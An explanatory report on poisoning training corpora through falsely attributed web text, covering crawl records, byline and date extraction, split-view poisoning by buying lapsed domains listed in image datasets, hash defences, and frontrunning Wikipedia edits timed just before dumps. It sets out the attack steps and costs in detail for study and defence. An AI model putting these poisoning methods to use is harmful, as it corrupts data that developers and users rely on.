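# How falsely attributed text can be planted in web-crawled training data

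## How web text and its labels reach a training corpus

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, developers adjust a model until it predicts the next word well across a training corpus of trillions of words. The corpus includes scientific papers and computer code, but in openly described corpora, most of the text comes from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so anyone can attempt poisoning, which means getting text into a training corpus to change what a model trained on it does or says.

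In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed to hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning that assumed an attacker could already alter the training data. They asked how an outsider could get anything into it. Researchers have since documented several routes: buying expired web domains, editing Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it, reviving or imitating publications, running networks of sites for crawlers, and posting in forums and comment sections.

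The curators who assemble a corpus often have a record of which site each text came from, when it was written or collected, and who wrote it. They use these source, date and author labels to decide what to keep, and a model can also learn from them. Planted text is falsely attributed if it carries a misleading label, and how easily an outsider can cause this depends on who writes the label.

### From page to corpus

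Web pages usually enter a training corpus through Common Crawl, a public archive built from regular crawls of the web, which curators use to build most open training corpora. Its crawler saves pages and follows their links to other pages. The archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, far less than the whole web, partly because many sites block crawlers. The crawler also estimates how fast each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). A page missing from one month's archive may well be in an earlier one.

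On 4 December 2013, Common Crawl fetched the second page of basketball posts on the website of an Orlando radio station. Merity (2014) printed the resulting record in *Navigating the WARC file format*, a guide for Common Crawl's users. The crawler received HTML, the code behind a web page, in which menus, links and scripts surround the writing. A corpus needs only the writing, so a program called an extractor removes the rest. Common Crawl also supplies plain text that has already been extracted, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, gives leftover menu text in it as a reason for going back to the raw HTML. A page that is mostly a list of headlines, as the radio station's probably was, might have little text left after extraction.

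*FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new pipeline, describes existing pipelines for web data as sharing largely the same core design but differing in their filters and classifiers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a count for each stage. The model's web text comes from 104 Common Crawl archives, the latest from December 2024.

| Stage | What the stage removes | Web documents left |
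|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | HTML code and page furniture | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | Pages from blocklisted addresses, very short or long pages, heavy repetition, spam phrases, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Copies that differ only slightly, for example in a header or footer | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Stretches of 500 bytes or more that recur | 9.7 billion |
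| Final mixture | Text that the curators sample out by topic and quality score | 3.15 billion |

About one stored document in eighty reached the final mixture. This ratio differs from the inclusion probability, meaning the chance that a text placed on a web page ends up in a finished training corpus, because the starting total counts every visit to a page separately. If the crawler saved an unchanged page on thirty visits, the pipeline drops twenty-nine copies and keeps one. A distinct page's chance of inclusion must therefore be better than one in eighty on average, though it depends heavily on the kind of page. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) treat the inclusion probability as the product of the chance that an outsider can put text on the page, the chance that the crawler and extractor keep it, and the chance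 that it passes the filters. They estimate it at a fraction of one percent for comments under web pages.

Labels matter at only some of these stages. The blocklist works on addresses, so a site's standing matters there. A small classifier computes the quality score from the wording alone, after training on question-and-answer and chat text as examples of good writing and on general web text as examples of bad. Among near-copies, the *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps the one the crawler collected most recently. That is a sensible way to get the current version of a page, but when several sites carry the same article, the surviving copy and its address may belong to a site that reprinted it. A curator who wanted to identify the original publisher would also have to keep the records of the discarded copies.

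The curators then mix the web text with other sources. In Olmo 3, the web supplies 76.1% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, as a separate source, supply 0.04%. Text from one crawl can also reach a model through several corpora. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes small models whose developers pooled Olmo 3's web data with two other corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, all three built from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates across the whole pool cut 11.6% of its tokens, mostly overlap between those three. The developers kept the original corpora's filters and trained no quality classifier of their own, so earlier curators' judgements about pages carried over into their models. Commercial developers seldom publish such counts, and how closely their pipelines resemble Olmo 3's is partly guesswork.

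### Index and snapshot datasets

Curators publish datasets in two ways, and the method determines when an outsider can interfere. Carlini and colleagues define one kind, an index dataset, as a list of *N* pairs (*url<sub>i</sub>*, *c<sub>i</sub>*), each a web address with a label or caption. The maker looked at address *i* at time *t<sub>i</sub>* but does not distribute what was there. Users download the content at a later time *t<sub>i</sub>′*. LAION-5B, a list of five billion image addresses with captions, is the standard example. Like other curators who publish lists, its makers wanted to avoid the expense of storing several hundred terabytes of images and the privacy and copyright problems that copies raise.

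A snapshot dataset stores the content *x<sub>i</sub>* as it was at time *t<sub>i</sub>*. Common Crawl's archives are snapshots, and so are Wikipedia's dumps, which are regular copies of its articles.

With an index dataset, whoever controls an address at *t<sub>i</sub>′* controls what the user downloads from it. The captions are stored in the published list, so Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who can replace an image but not its caption. As a defence, they propose that the dataset's maker publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the content, beside each address so that users can reject anything that has changed. But this check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing.

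Outsiders cannot alter a snapshot once its maker has stored it, so a vandal's edit that is on the page at *t<sub>i</sub>* stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page a few minutes later. Defences therefore have to work before or during the copying, for instance through a delay that gives moderators time to act, or a random order of copying. Training corpora for language models come mostly from snapshots, while the ten index datasets that Carlini and colleagues tested all consist of images.

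### What a crawl record holds

Common Crawl stores each page in WARC (Web ARChive), a format that national libraries and the Internet Archive developed together. *The WARC Format 1.0*, published by their consortium, the IIPC, defines the fields that the crawler fills in. These include the address the crawler requested and the time the capture began. Other fields can hold the server's IP address and a digest, which is a fingerprint of the content.

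For the radio station's page, the crawler's fields give the full web address, the time (16:47:32 UTC), the server's numeric address and two digests. The record then lists the headers that the station's server sent with the page, which the crawler copied without checking. These name the server software, give the server's own date and time, and include a line called "X-hacker", which invites anyone reading it to apply for a job at Automattic, a web software company. That line is harmless, but a site's operator can put nearly anything in the headers, so they are less reliable than the fields the crawler writes itself.

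The crawler's timestamp and the server's can differ even when nobody has falsified either. Common Crawl's correction notice, *WARC Content-Type header in revisit records*, reproduces a record from 6 February 2026 for a page on the German Wikipedia. The crawler's time is 22:04:59 UTC and the server's is 10:55:35, about eleven hours earlier, presumably because one of Wikipedia's caches sent a stored response.

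The Last-Modified server header gives the time at which a page last changed, which can help date its text. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014), a paper on web archives, warns against confusing this time with the time of capture. In one of its examples, an archive captured a page in March 2008 whose server gave December 2002 as the last change. Other servers send the current time with every response, which makes every page look new. The header is also optional, whereas the address and the time of fetching appear for every page, both in the record itself and in the much smaller index that Common Crawl publishes with each archive. That index did not include Last-Modified times, so Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, added them to study how the web changed over the years from a single archive.

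### How a byline becomes a label

The crawl record has no field for author or publication date, so anyone who wants them has to take them from the page. Trafilatura, a free tool with public source code, extracts both along with the main text. Its users include Hugging Face, NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI and the Internet Archive.

The program begins with invisible tags in the page's header, which website software fills in for search engines and social networks. It recognises seventeen names for an author tag in one family of tags alone. It discards any single-word result as unlikely to be a person's name. It then looks for a block of structured data, also invisible, which can override the tags. If it still has no author, it searches the visible page for something laid out like a byline. A user can supply a list of names to ignore. No step compares the name with anything outside the page,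 and it is hard to see how an extractor could.

Trafilatura also records whatever web address the page specifies for itself, and uses the address the page was fetched from only if the page specifies none. Pages can have an innocent reason to specify an address, since a publisher with one article at several addresses often marks one as the main version. But a curator who relies on Trafilatura's address is using a label that the page's owner can set instead of the one the crawler recorded. Curators can avoid this by taking the address from the crawl record, which already includes it.

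Trafilatura extracts dates with htmldate, a companion program that Adrien Barbaresi published in 2020. Htmldate looks for dates in the header tags, then in structural markers elsewhere in the HTML, and finally guesses from the text itself. According to its documentation, the URL or the server's response alone is often not enough to date a page, so the program needs the page's contents. The documentation also states that if htmldate finds only a year and the user has asked for a full date, it fills in the middle of that year. A label can therefore give a specific day when the page gave only a year.

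### Who writes the label

The owner of a page can freely set its byline, publication date, the site name in its tags and, for practical purposes, the server headers. The crawler itself records the address it requested and the time it fetched the page. An outsider cannot write those labels, but whoever controls a site controls what the crawler finds at its address.

Platform-recorded labels fall in between. A hosting service attaches them to text that other people contribute, such as the account and time of a Wikipedia edit or forum post. The contributor usually picks the account name, which need not be a real name, but does not set the time. Once a crawler has stored the page's HTML, a forum's timestamp looks like any other text. A stranger's site could display an identical one, so only the crawler's record of the address ties the timestamp to the forum.

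Curators want labels so that they can block some sites, as the *Olmo 3* blocklist does, and favour others, as when they add Wikipedia as a separate source. Labels also let them select text by date, for example to exclude anything later than a cutoff or to find writing from before chatbots became common.

A more recent method includes the label in the training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. They trained the model to predict only the document, not the label. After training, a user can put a real or invented web address before a request to get the kind of text the address suggests. Gao and colleagues also tried topics as labels, and an author's name or a year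 could be used in the same way. A developer might then ask for text as a trusted human author would have written it, and the output would depend partly on the text attributed to that author in the corpus.

### Three forms of false attribution

The simplest form of false attribution is publishing text under someone else's name. Whoever writes the page also writes the byline, so this only requires typing the name, and the extractor will pass it on. The false byline may have no effect, because none of the stages that *Olmo 3* describes for web text uses bylines, but a byline in the body of an article can stay in the text and reach the model.

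Text can also appear on a site whose previous owner earned its reputation. Every label the crawler recorded may be accurate, since it did fetch the page from that address at that time. But the site gained its readers' trust, its inbound links and its place on lists under the previous owner. Security researchers call what remains residual trust, though "inherited trust" describes it better, since the new owner benefits from it. Checking the address against the crawl record does not reveal the change of owner. A curator would need to know when the domain changed hands.

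The remaining form is text with a wrong date, which crawl records can partly check. Text in a 2013 crawl existed in 2013, whatever date the page displays. If a page is dated 2013 but first appears in a 2026 crawl, the crawl record does not support its date. A late first capture is only weak evidence that the date is false, because the crawler misses much of the web and rarely revisits quiet pages, and many correctly dated old pages therefore also appear late. A curator who required an early capture would get trustworthy dates but lose much genuine old writing.

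### Training and retrieval

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer through training or through retrieval, in which the chatbot looks up web pages while it answers. News reports about planted text often fail to distinguish the two. Retrieval does not use the training corpus or the filters described above. It depends only on which pages a search service ranks highly at that moment.

Changes to the web affect retrieval much sooner than they affect pretraining. A false article that went online in January 2025 could have appeared in a searching chatbot's answers within days, but it could not have entered Olmo 3's pretraining web text, which stops at the end of 2024. Deleting the article or dropping it from search results soon ends its effect through retrieval, but does not remove the copies in old crawl archives or whatever a model has already learned from them. Graf and colleagues note that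 repairing a poisoned model may mean retraining it from scratch.

When a chatbot repeats a false claim and links to the page that carries it, it most likely found the page through a web search just before answering. To show that training was responsible, an investigator needs to find the text in a published corpus, get the same answer from the model with web search turned off, or, best of all, compare models trained with and without the planted text. An answer given without search is still not conclusive, because the model may have learned the claim from another page that repeated it.

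## 2023: Buying lapsed domains listed in dataset indexes

Earlier papers on poisoning only briefly discussed how an attacker would get access to the training data. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) considers attacks by an insider who alters the data or by someone who intercepts and changes it as it crosses a network. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis acknowledged that planting samples in a curated dataset could be difficult in practice, and showed that their attacks also worked on uncurated data. They still assumed an attacker who could change both the images and the captions. In slides for a later talk, Carlini and colleagues counted about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on AI models, and almost no real attacks.

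Lapsed domains, which security researchers had studied for years, turned out to supply the missing access. A domain's owner leases it, usually by the year, and once the owner stops paying, the domain lapses and anyone may register it. Every old link to the site then leads to a server that the new owner controls. Carlini and colleagues list ways that buyers had already used the trust placed in the old sites. Some took over the domains of defunct banks. Others served malware from domains that working websites still loaded code from, took over the previous owner's email addresses, or just showed advertising to visitors. A dataset index is also a list of links, and it can easily still include a site after the owner has let the domain lapse.

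### Old captions on new images

Carlini and colleagues posted their paper in February 2023, and a revised version appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the dataset's maker and its users see different content at the same web address.

If an attacker takes over an address between the maker's visit at *t<sub>i</sub>* and the user's download at *t<sub>i</sub>′*, the user trains on the pair (*x<sub>i</sub>′*, *c<sub>i</sub>*), where *x<sub>i</sub>′* is the new content and the caption *c<sub>i</sub>* still describes the old image. The attacker needs no inside knowledge, because the list is public, and does not have to guess *t<sub>i</sub>′*, because every download after the takeover gets the new content. But the attacker cannot add addresses to the list or change captions.

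Suppose that in 2021 a fruit grower's website shows a photograph captioned "ripe apple on a branch", and a dataset's maker stores the image's address and caption. The grower later closes the business, the domain lapses, and a buyer registers it and serves a photograph of a teapot from the same address. A researcher who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets the teapot with the caption "ripe apple on a branch". The caption was accurate when the maker stored it, and the address is still correct, but the old caption is now falsely attached to a new image without anyone having altered the index.

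The dataset's maker copied each caption from a web page's description of an image, which fixed the caption in the index. The page and the image can sit on different domains, so the caption's writer may have had no connection to the lapsed domain. Buyers cannot edit the captions, but they can read them all in advance and favour domains whose captions suit them. In three of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, the label is a person's name, usually a celebrity's. Replacing a photograph listed in one of these datasets would put one person's face under another person's name.

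### How much of each dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues measured the exposure by looking up every domain in ten datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as lapsed only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted it as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale, which excludes domains that speculators held for resale. The table gives their figures for eight of the ten datasets, along with the defence each had by the time the paper was revised.

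| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On lapsed domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | Perceptual only |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | Added after the warning |
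| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | Yes, though few users checked them |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Yes, though few users checked them |

Older datasets generally have a larger share of their images on lapsed domains, although COYO-700M had a larger share than CC3M, which is four years older. In the 2023 version of the paper, the attacker has a budget of $10,000, enough to buy domains hosting between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The table in the revised version uses a budget of $1,000, but the text beside it still gives the earlier range.

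The best-known figure is $60 a year, which would have let a buyer control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. As a proportion of the data, this was as much as many earlier poisoning attacks had needed.

Some of a dataset's domains can lapse before its release, so even people who download it immediately may receive planted content. Carlini and colleagues measured COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it came out, and found that 0.1% of its images already had addresses on lapsed domains that together cost less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, and some of the first sites they visited had disappeared by the time they published it.

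### Who was still downloading

An attack on an index affects only people who download the images after the takeover. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, three that held the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. They answered each image request with a "not found" reply. Each home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner, but nobody accepted.

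The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. An internet address was counted as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images that the researchers controlled, including some from all six domains. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for listed images. For CC3M, these two conditions reduced the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64. The count would have excluded anyone who spread a download over several machines, so the true number of downloads is probably higher.

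Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious domain owner could have poisoned. The paper's revised version says the server ran for twelve months but still gives "six months" beside this total, so the monthly rate is uncertain. The researchers could not tell from the logs how many downloads led to a trained model, or to one that anybody used. People seldom downloaded the billion-image datasets whole, but they did download smaller subsets, such as LAION-Aesthetics, and a changed image would reach those users too.

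### A simulated attack

In the simulation, Carlini and colleagues altered only their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained a CLIP model on that copy. CLIP models learn from captioned images to score how well an image matches a piece of text, and can then classify new images.

For each of ten objects, such as an apple, the researchers found 1,000 images that had the object's name in their captions and were hosted on buyable domains, then replaced them all with the same unrelated picture. The trained model classified the substituted picture as the object in six of the ten cases. The researchers also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag harmless pictures as sexual content. They put each of ten harmless pictures under 1,000 captions from entries that LAION's index marks as unsafe, and the filter wrongly flagged nine of the ten pictures.

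A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, the figure given in the body of the paper; the 0.000025% in an appendix is a misprint. Because training a CLIP model is expensive, the researchers ran all twenty attacks in one training run, so the model learned from about 20,000 replaced images, or 0.005% of the dataset. The success rates are rough because each is based on ten cases and a single model. They do establish that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions, although Carlini and Terzis had assumed such control two years earlier.

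This attack would have cost more than $60. That amount covers the cheapest images regardless of their captions, but the simulation needed a thousand suitable captions for every target. The budget for each of the two goals was $1,000, which almost anyone could still afford.

### Signs of real use

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by looking for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They had CC3M's original images for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images in CC3M, they found one match, owned by a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison, which counted any change to a file, found two more. Both still had their original owners, but their domain records had lapsed for a while and the sites had re-encoded their images.

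The speculator's advertisements are a small, real example of the mismatch. Anyone who downloaded CC3M after that purchase could have received advertisements with captions written for other pictures, although nobody had intended to poison the dataset.

LAION-400M was harder to check. Carlini and colleagues compared its state at release in November 2021 with their downloads from April and August 2022, and by August 183 million of its 408 million images had changed at least slightly. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious. They could have missed a careful attacker who controlled a few hundred images on one domain. The search also covered only two datasets and ended in 2022, before the paper made the method public.

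### Why stored text is different

Most text corpora are snapshots, so nobody can alter them afterwards by buying a domain. This is probably true of the text in RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon language models, even though Carlini and colleagues' revised paper puts 0.24% of the dataset on lapsed domains. RefinedWeb is one of three datasets they added that came out after their first version, and they give its size as 276 million. TII's documentation, *Falcon RefinedWeb*, describes 968 million web pages, whose text comes with the download. The dataset also lists links to the images on those pages, with their descriptions. The 276 million therefore cannot be a count of pages. It is most likely a count of image links, since the other two additions also combine text with images. If so, the 0.24% refers to images that users would have to fetch themselves, not to the text that Falcon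 was trained on.

Some text datasets are published as indexes. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a searchable list of 122 million documents from the websites of German academic institutions, published with software for retrieving them. Each document's identifier is part of a SHA-256 hash of its extracted text, so a user can check whether the wording of a retrieved page has changed. Lapsed domains are also unlikely to be a problem, because the crawls stayed within about 150 domains belonging to institutions that award doctorates. An index of sites run by small businesses or hobbyists would be far more exposed.

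A bought domain affects a dataset of stored text through later crawls, which save whatever the new owner has written. No old caption contradicts the new text, and the domain keeps the trust it had under its previous owner. If a developer puts domain names before documents, as Gao and colleagues did, the model would also learn to associate the new owner's writing with the old name. People who revive defunct news sites on their original domains rely on this method.

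Carlini and colleagues did not measure how much text gets into corpora this way. The route is less certain than an index, because the text has to pass the crawler, the extractor and the filters, whereas users of an index will request every listed address. A curator can defend against it by comparing the date of a domain's last registration with the date of the crawl, and treating text from after a change of owner as coming from a new source. Registration records can raise false alarms, as they did for two CC3M domains that looked newly bought but were not, so a curator would have to check the records against other evidence before dropping a site.

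### Hash checks and their cost

Carlini and colleagues propose that the maker of an index publish a hash, *H*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), of each file's content as first seen. The user's software then computes *H*(*x<sub>i</sub>′*) from the download and discards the file if the two values differ. *H* should be a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, which gives a completely different value if even one pixel changes. Finding a second file with the same value is meant to be infeasible.

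Carlini and colleagues measured how much data the check would discard, using a 2018 copy of CC3M. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals. The search for real attacks suggests that nearly all of the other 1.8 million had changed for innocent reasons, such as a site resizing its pictures or saving them in another format. Enforcing the check would have left only a third of the dataset for training. As far as anyone knows, the only unwanted images it would have kept out were one speculator's advertisements.

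A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would save most of those pictures, and COYO-700M came with such hashes. But they offer little protection against a deliberate attacker, who can craft an image with the same perceptual hash as a quite different one. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a defence without serious drawbacks would need a new idea.

They also call the cryptographic check perfect protection against split-view poisoning, but it only detects changes made after the dataset's maker computes the hash. The 2025 study *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that the curators of the dataset CommonPool first took image addresses and captions from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, then downloaded the images. If a domain changed hands and its image was replaced between the snapshot and the download, the curators would have hashed the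 replacement, and the check would later accept it.

A published hash is also useless if nobody checks it. FaceScrub and PubFig both had hashes, but neither had an official download program. Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset checked them. Large datasets are easier to fix, because about three quarters of the requests in the study came from a single program, img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check hashes to img2dataset and wrote to the makers of all ten datasets. Six datasets, including the LAION datasets, CC3M and Conceptual 12M, then had SHA-256 hashes published by their makers.

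### The reviewers' objection

The conference accepted the paper and published its reviewers' main reservation with it. The reviewers wrote that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw in any established security mechanism and no new vulnerability. One such protection, checking a download against a published hash, has long been an ordinary precaution.

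Carlini and colleagues accepted the premise but replied that the unprotected cases included every large dataset of the past decade, three of them released after their paper first appeared. They compared the problem to SQL injection, an attack on databases that still succeeds because programmers do not always apply a complete remedy that has existed for many years. They added that dataset makers have a reason to omit hashes, which shrink a dataset like CC3M to a third of its size. LAION had made its hashes optional because many people care more about a model's accuracy than its security.

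The reply is persuasive about practice, though "every" goes too far. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released CommonPool in *DataComp* only about two months after the first version of the poisoning paper. CommonPool indexed 12.8 billion captioned images, making it the largest public index of its kind at the time. They included a SHA-256 hash for each image and cited the poisoning paper as the reason. The reviewers were right that the weakness was ordinary, but it had gone unfixed in datasets that people were downloading more than a hundred times a month, and the poisoning paper led several dataset makers to fix it.

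### What dataset makers did next

Dataset makers have mostly kept publishing lists of links, but with hashes added. LAION took LAION-5B offline at the end of 2023, after researchers found that it contained links to images of child abuse, and LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. This is still a list of links with text, but each of its 5.5 billion entries includes a hash of the image file, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. LAION has its own reason to keep using links. When people ask it to remove their pictures, it can reply, as it does in *Questions, answered*, that its datasets contain none.

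Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024), in *Public Domain 12M*, stored copies of all their images instead of relying on links, partly because other people can change what a link leads to. They write that links would need regular monitoring to be as stable. Storing copies rules out split-view poisoning and doesn't lose images when the originals change harmlessly, so it is the better defence where it is legal. Meyer and colleagues could do this because they used only works in the public domain or with an equivalent licence, which left 12.4 million images, about a thousandth of CommonPool.

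Developers still download from the old lists. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl of DataComp addresses in which 372 million download attempts had produced 283 million files (76.1%). The crawl later dropped almost half of those files, mostly because the images were too small.

Two practices that developers adopted for other reasons probably also help. One is recaptioning, in which a model writes a new caption for each downloaded image. If the model looks only at the image, it should caption the teapot as a teapot. The buyer still controls the image but can no longer pair it with a caption someone else wrote. The other practice is filtering out images that match their captions poorly, as several of the baseline methods in *DataComp* do. A filter run on the images as downloaded might remove many teapots labelled as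 apples. Carlini and colleagues trained on their replaced images without recaptioning or filtering them, so their success rates do not account for either practice.

### Government guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, guidance written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes split-view poisoning, repeats the $60 and $1,000 figures, and calls the attack a viable threat from people with few resources. The guidance contains no new measurements and reports no real attack, so it is not further evidence for the 2023 findings.

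The agencies advise curators to publish a hash for all the raw data a dataset refers to, and users to discard any data that doesn't match its hash. They also advise curators to download their own datasets again periodically and remove or review anything that has changed. This could save many images that a strict hash check would discard, because a curator could confirm that a resized image is harmless and publish a new hash for it. But reviewing the changes would take a lot of work. CC3M is a small dataset by current standards, and its curators would have had 1.8 million changed images to review.

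The agencies acknowledge that hashes do not help with crawled text, because no trusted original exists to compute them from. A page may change completely between two visits for legitimate reasons. They instead recommend consensus, an idea from Carlini and colleagues. Under this rule, an image and its caption, for example, are trusted only if the same pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. The agencies also advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly to avoid it until better infrastructure exists. Few developers of language models could follow that advice, given how much of their text comes from crawls. The consensus rule is also hard to apply to text. Pipelines like Olmo 3's delete repeated copies, so a curator would have to count the copies first, and much valuable writing, such as a local newspaper's own reporting,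 may appear on only one site.

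## 2023: Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

In their 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues described a second attack, on snapshot datasets, which they called frontrunning poisoning. An outsider changes a page shortly before a curator copies it, so that any correction comes too late to be included in the copy.

Their example was Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) describes material from Wikipedia and its sister projects as widely used to train and test language models. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. Its share of a current corpus such as Olmo 3's is far smaller.

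### Why quick reverts seemed to be enough

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles without an account, and changes go live immediately. Volunteers watch the list of recent changes, and anyone can revert an edit, restoring the earlier text. *HelloFresh* (2024), a paper that tests models on editors' decisions, reports that users reverted about 300,000 of the roughly 7 million edits made in January 2024. Editors also find many hoax articles quickly, according to earlier research reviewed in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025). Someone who vandalised an article at a random moment would therefore have little chance of getting the change into a training corpus.

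But curators mostly don't take their Wikipedia text from the live site. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape it, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs it, publishes regular dumps instead. BERT's developers advised anyone repeating their work to download the latest one. In 2022, the process that made a dump copied each article once. If an edit went live at time *e*, the process copied the article at *t<sub>i</sub>*, and an editor reverted the edit at *r*, the dump contained the edit whenever

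*e* < *t<sub>i</sub>* < *r*.

Reverting an edit after a dump is taken corrects later dumps but not that one. Wikimedia deletes old dumps after about six months, according to *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, which archives a set of them so that others can repeat work based on that data. Datasets made from a dump can stay in use much longer.

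Some short-lived edits get into every dump by chance. Users make about 300,000 edits a month that are later reverted, or about 400 an hour. If each lasts 2.5 hours, the average Carlini and colleagues give for the English Wikipedia, about a thousand are live at any moment. Most are probably mistakes, tests or crude jokes, scattered over millions of articles. Frontrunning would let an attacker choose what text gets into the dump and in which article.

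### Measuring the attack without editing anything

Carlini and colleagues used only public records to estimate how often the attack would succeed. They needed to know how accurately an outsider could predict when a dump would copy a given article, and how long bad edits last. They never edited Wikipedia, because they thought it would be unethical to plant bad edits and time the reverts, so the study did not test whether a planted edit would reach a dump or affect a model.

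In 2022, the English Wikipedia's dumps ran twice a month on a published schedule. Each took nearly a day and went through the articles in the same order. Wikimedia did not publish when it copied each article, so the researchers reconstructed those times for past dumps. The reconstructed times could be off by at most 27 minutes on average. When the researchers used past dumps to predict the next one, most predictions came within about 30 minutes of the reconstructed time. They added the two errors and assumed that an attacker could predict the true time to within an hour on average.

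To measure how long edits last, the researchers searched the comments on all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for phrases that editors use when reverting. They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it.

| Time since the edit | Share of reverts made by then |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% |
| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | about 90% |

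These figures understate how long bad edits lasted. If vandalism sat in an article for a week and somebody fixed a comma just before an editor reverted the vandalism, the method counts only the time since the comma was fixed. It also misses vandalism that nobody reverted.

More recent data on newcomers suggest that many edits do last longer. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examines 16,381 article edits by new users that Wikipedia had tagged as reverted. Of these, 12,666 (77%) were undone within 48 hours, 1,375 of them by the newcomers themselves. The comparison is loose, because editors may see a newcomer's clumsy sentence as less urgent to fix than obvious vandalism. They might also see a planted falsehood in good prose as less urgent.

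### Why the estimate is only 6.5%

Carlini and colleagues estimate that planted edits would succeed for 6.5% of English articles. This is much lower than the roughly one-third success rate one might expect if about 32% of reverts take more than an hour and an attacker can edit within an hour of the copying time. The estimate is lower because an edit can fail in two ways, and because they resolved every uncertainty against the attacker.

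An edit made too late misses the dump, because the process has already copied the article. If the attacker makes it too early, an editor may revert it before the copy. Allowing a wider margin reduces the first risk and increases the second. The researchers knew each copying time only to within an interval, so they counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest possible time and survived until the latest possible one. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the edit to article *i* comes before the earliest possible copying time and 0 if it does not, and let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that someone reverts it before the latest possible one. For *N* articles, the expected share of successful edits is at least

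(1/*N*) Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*).

The highest value they found was 0.065. They chose in hindsight the margin that gave this value, which favours the attacker somewhat, as they acknowledge. But they also assumed the attacker would try only once per article, and a persistent attacker could try again after a revert.

To reach the 6.5%, an attacker would have to edit all of the English Wikipedia's more than six million articles within about a day. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks the addresses of vandals, so Carlini and colleagues expect the share of Wikipedia that someone could really rewrite to be lower. The conference's reviewers also questioned whether poisoning at scale would remain feasible. Even if it did, 6.5% of Wikipedia would be less than 0.003% of the tokens in a corpus with Olmo 3's proportions.

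The limits matter much less to someone who wants to change only a few articles. For them, 6.5% is better read as the chance that a single edit succeeds, and the true chance is probably higher. The attack is therefore a more plausible way to plant a few specific claims than to corrupt Wikipedia generally.

### Other languages

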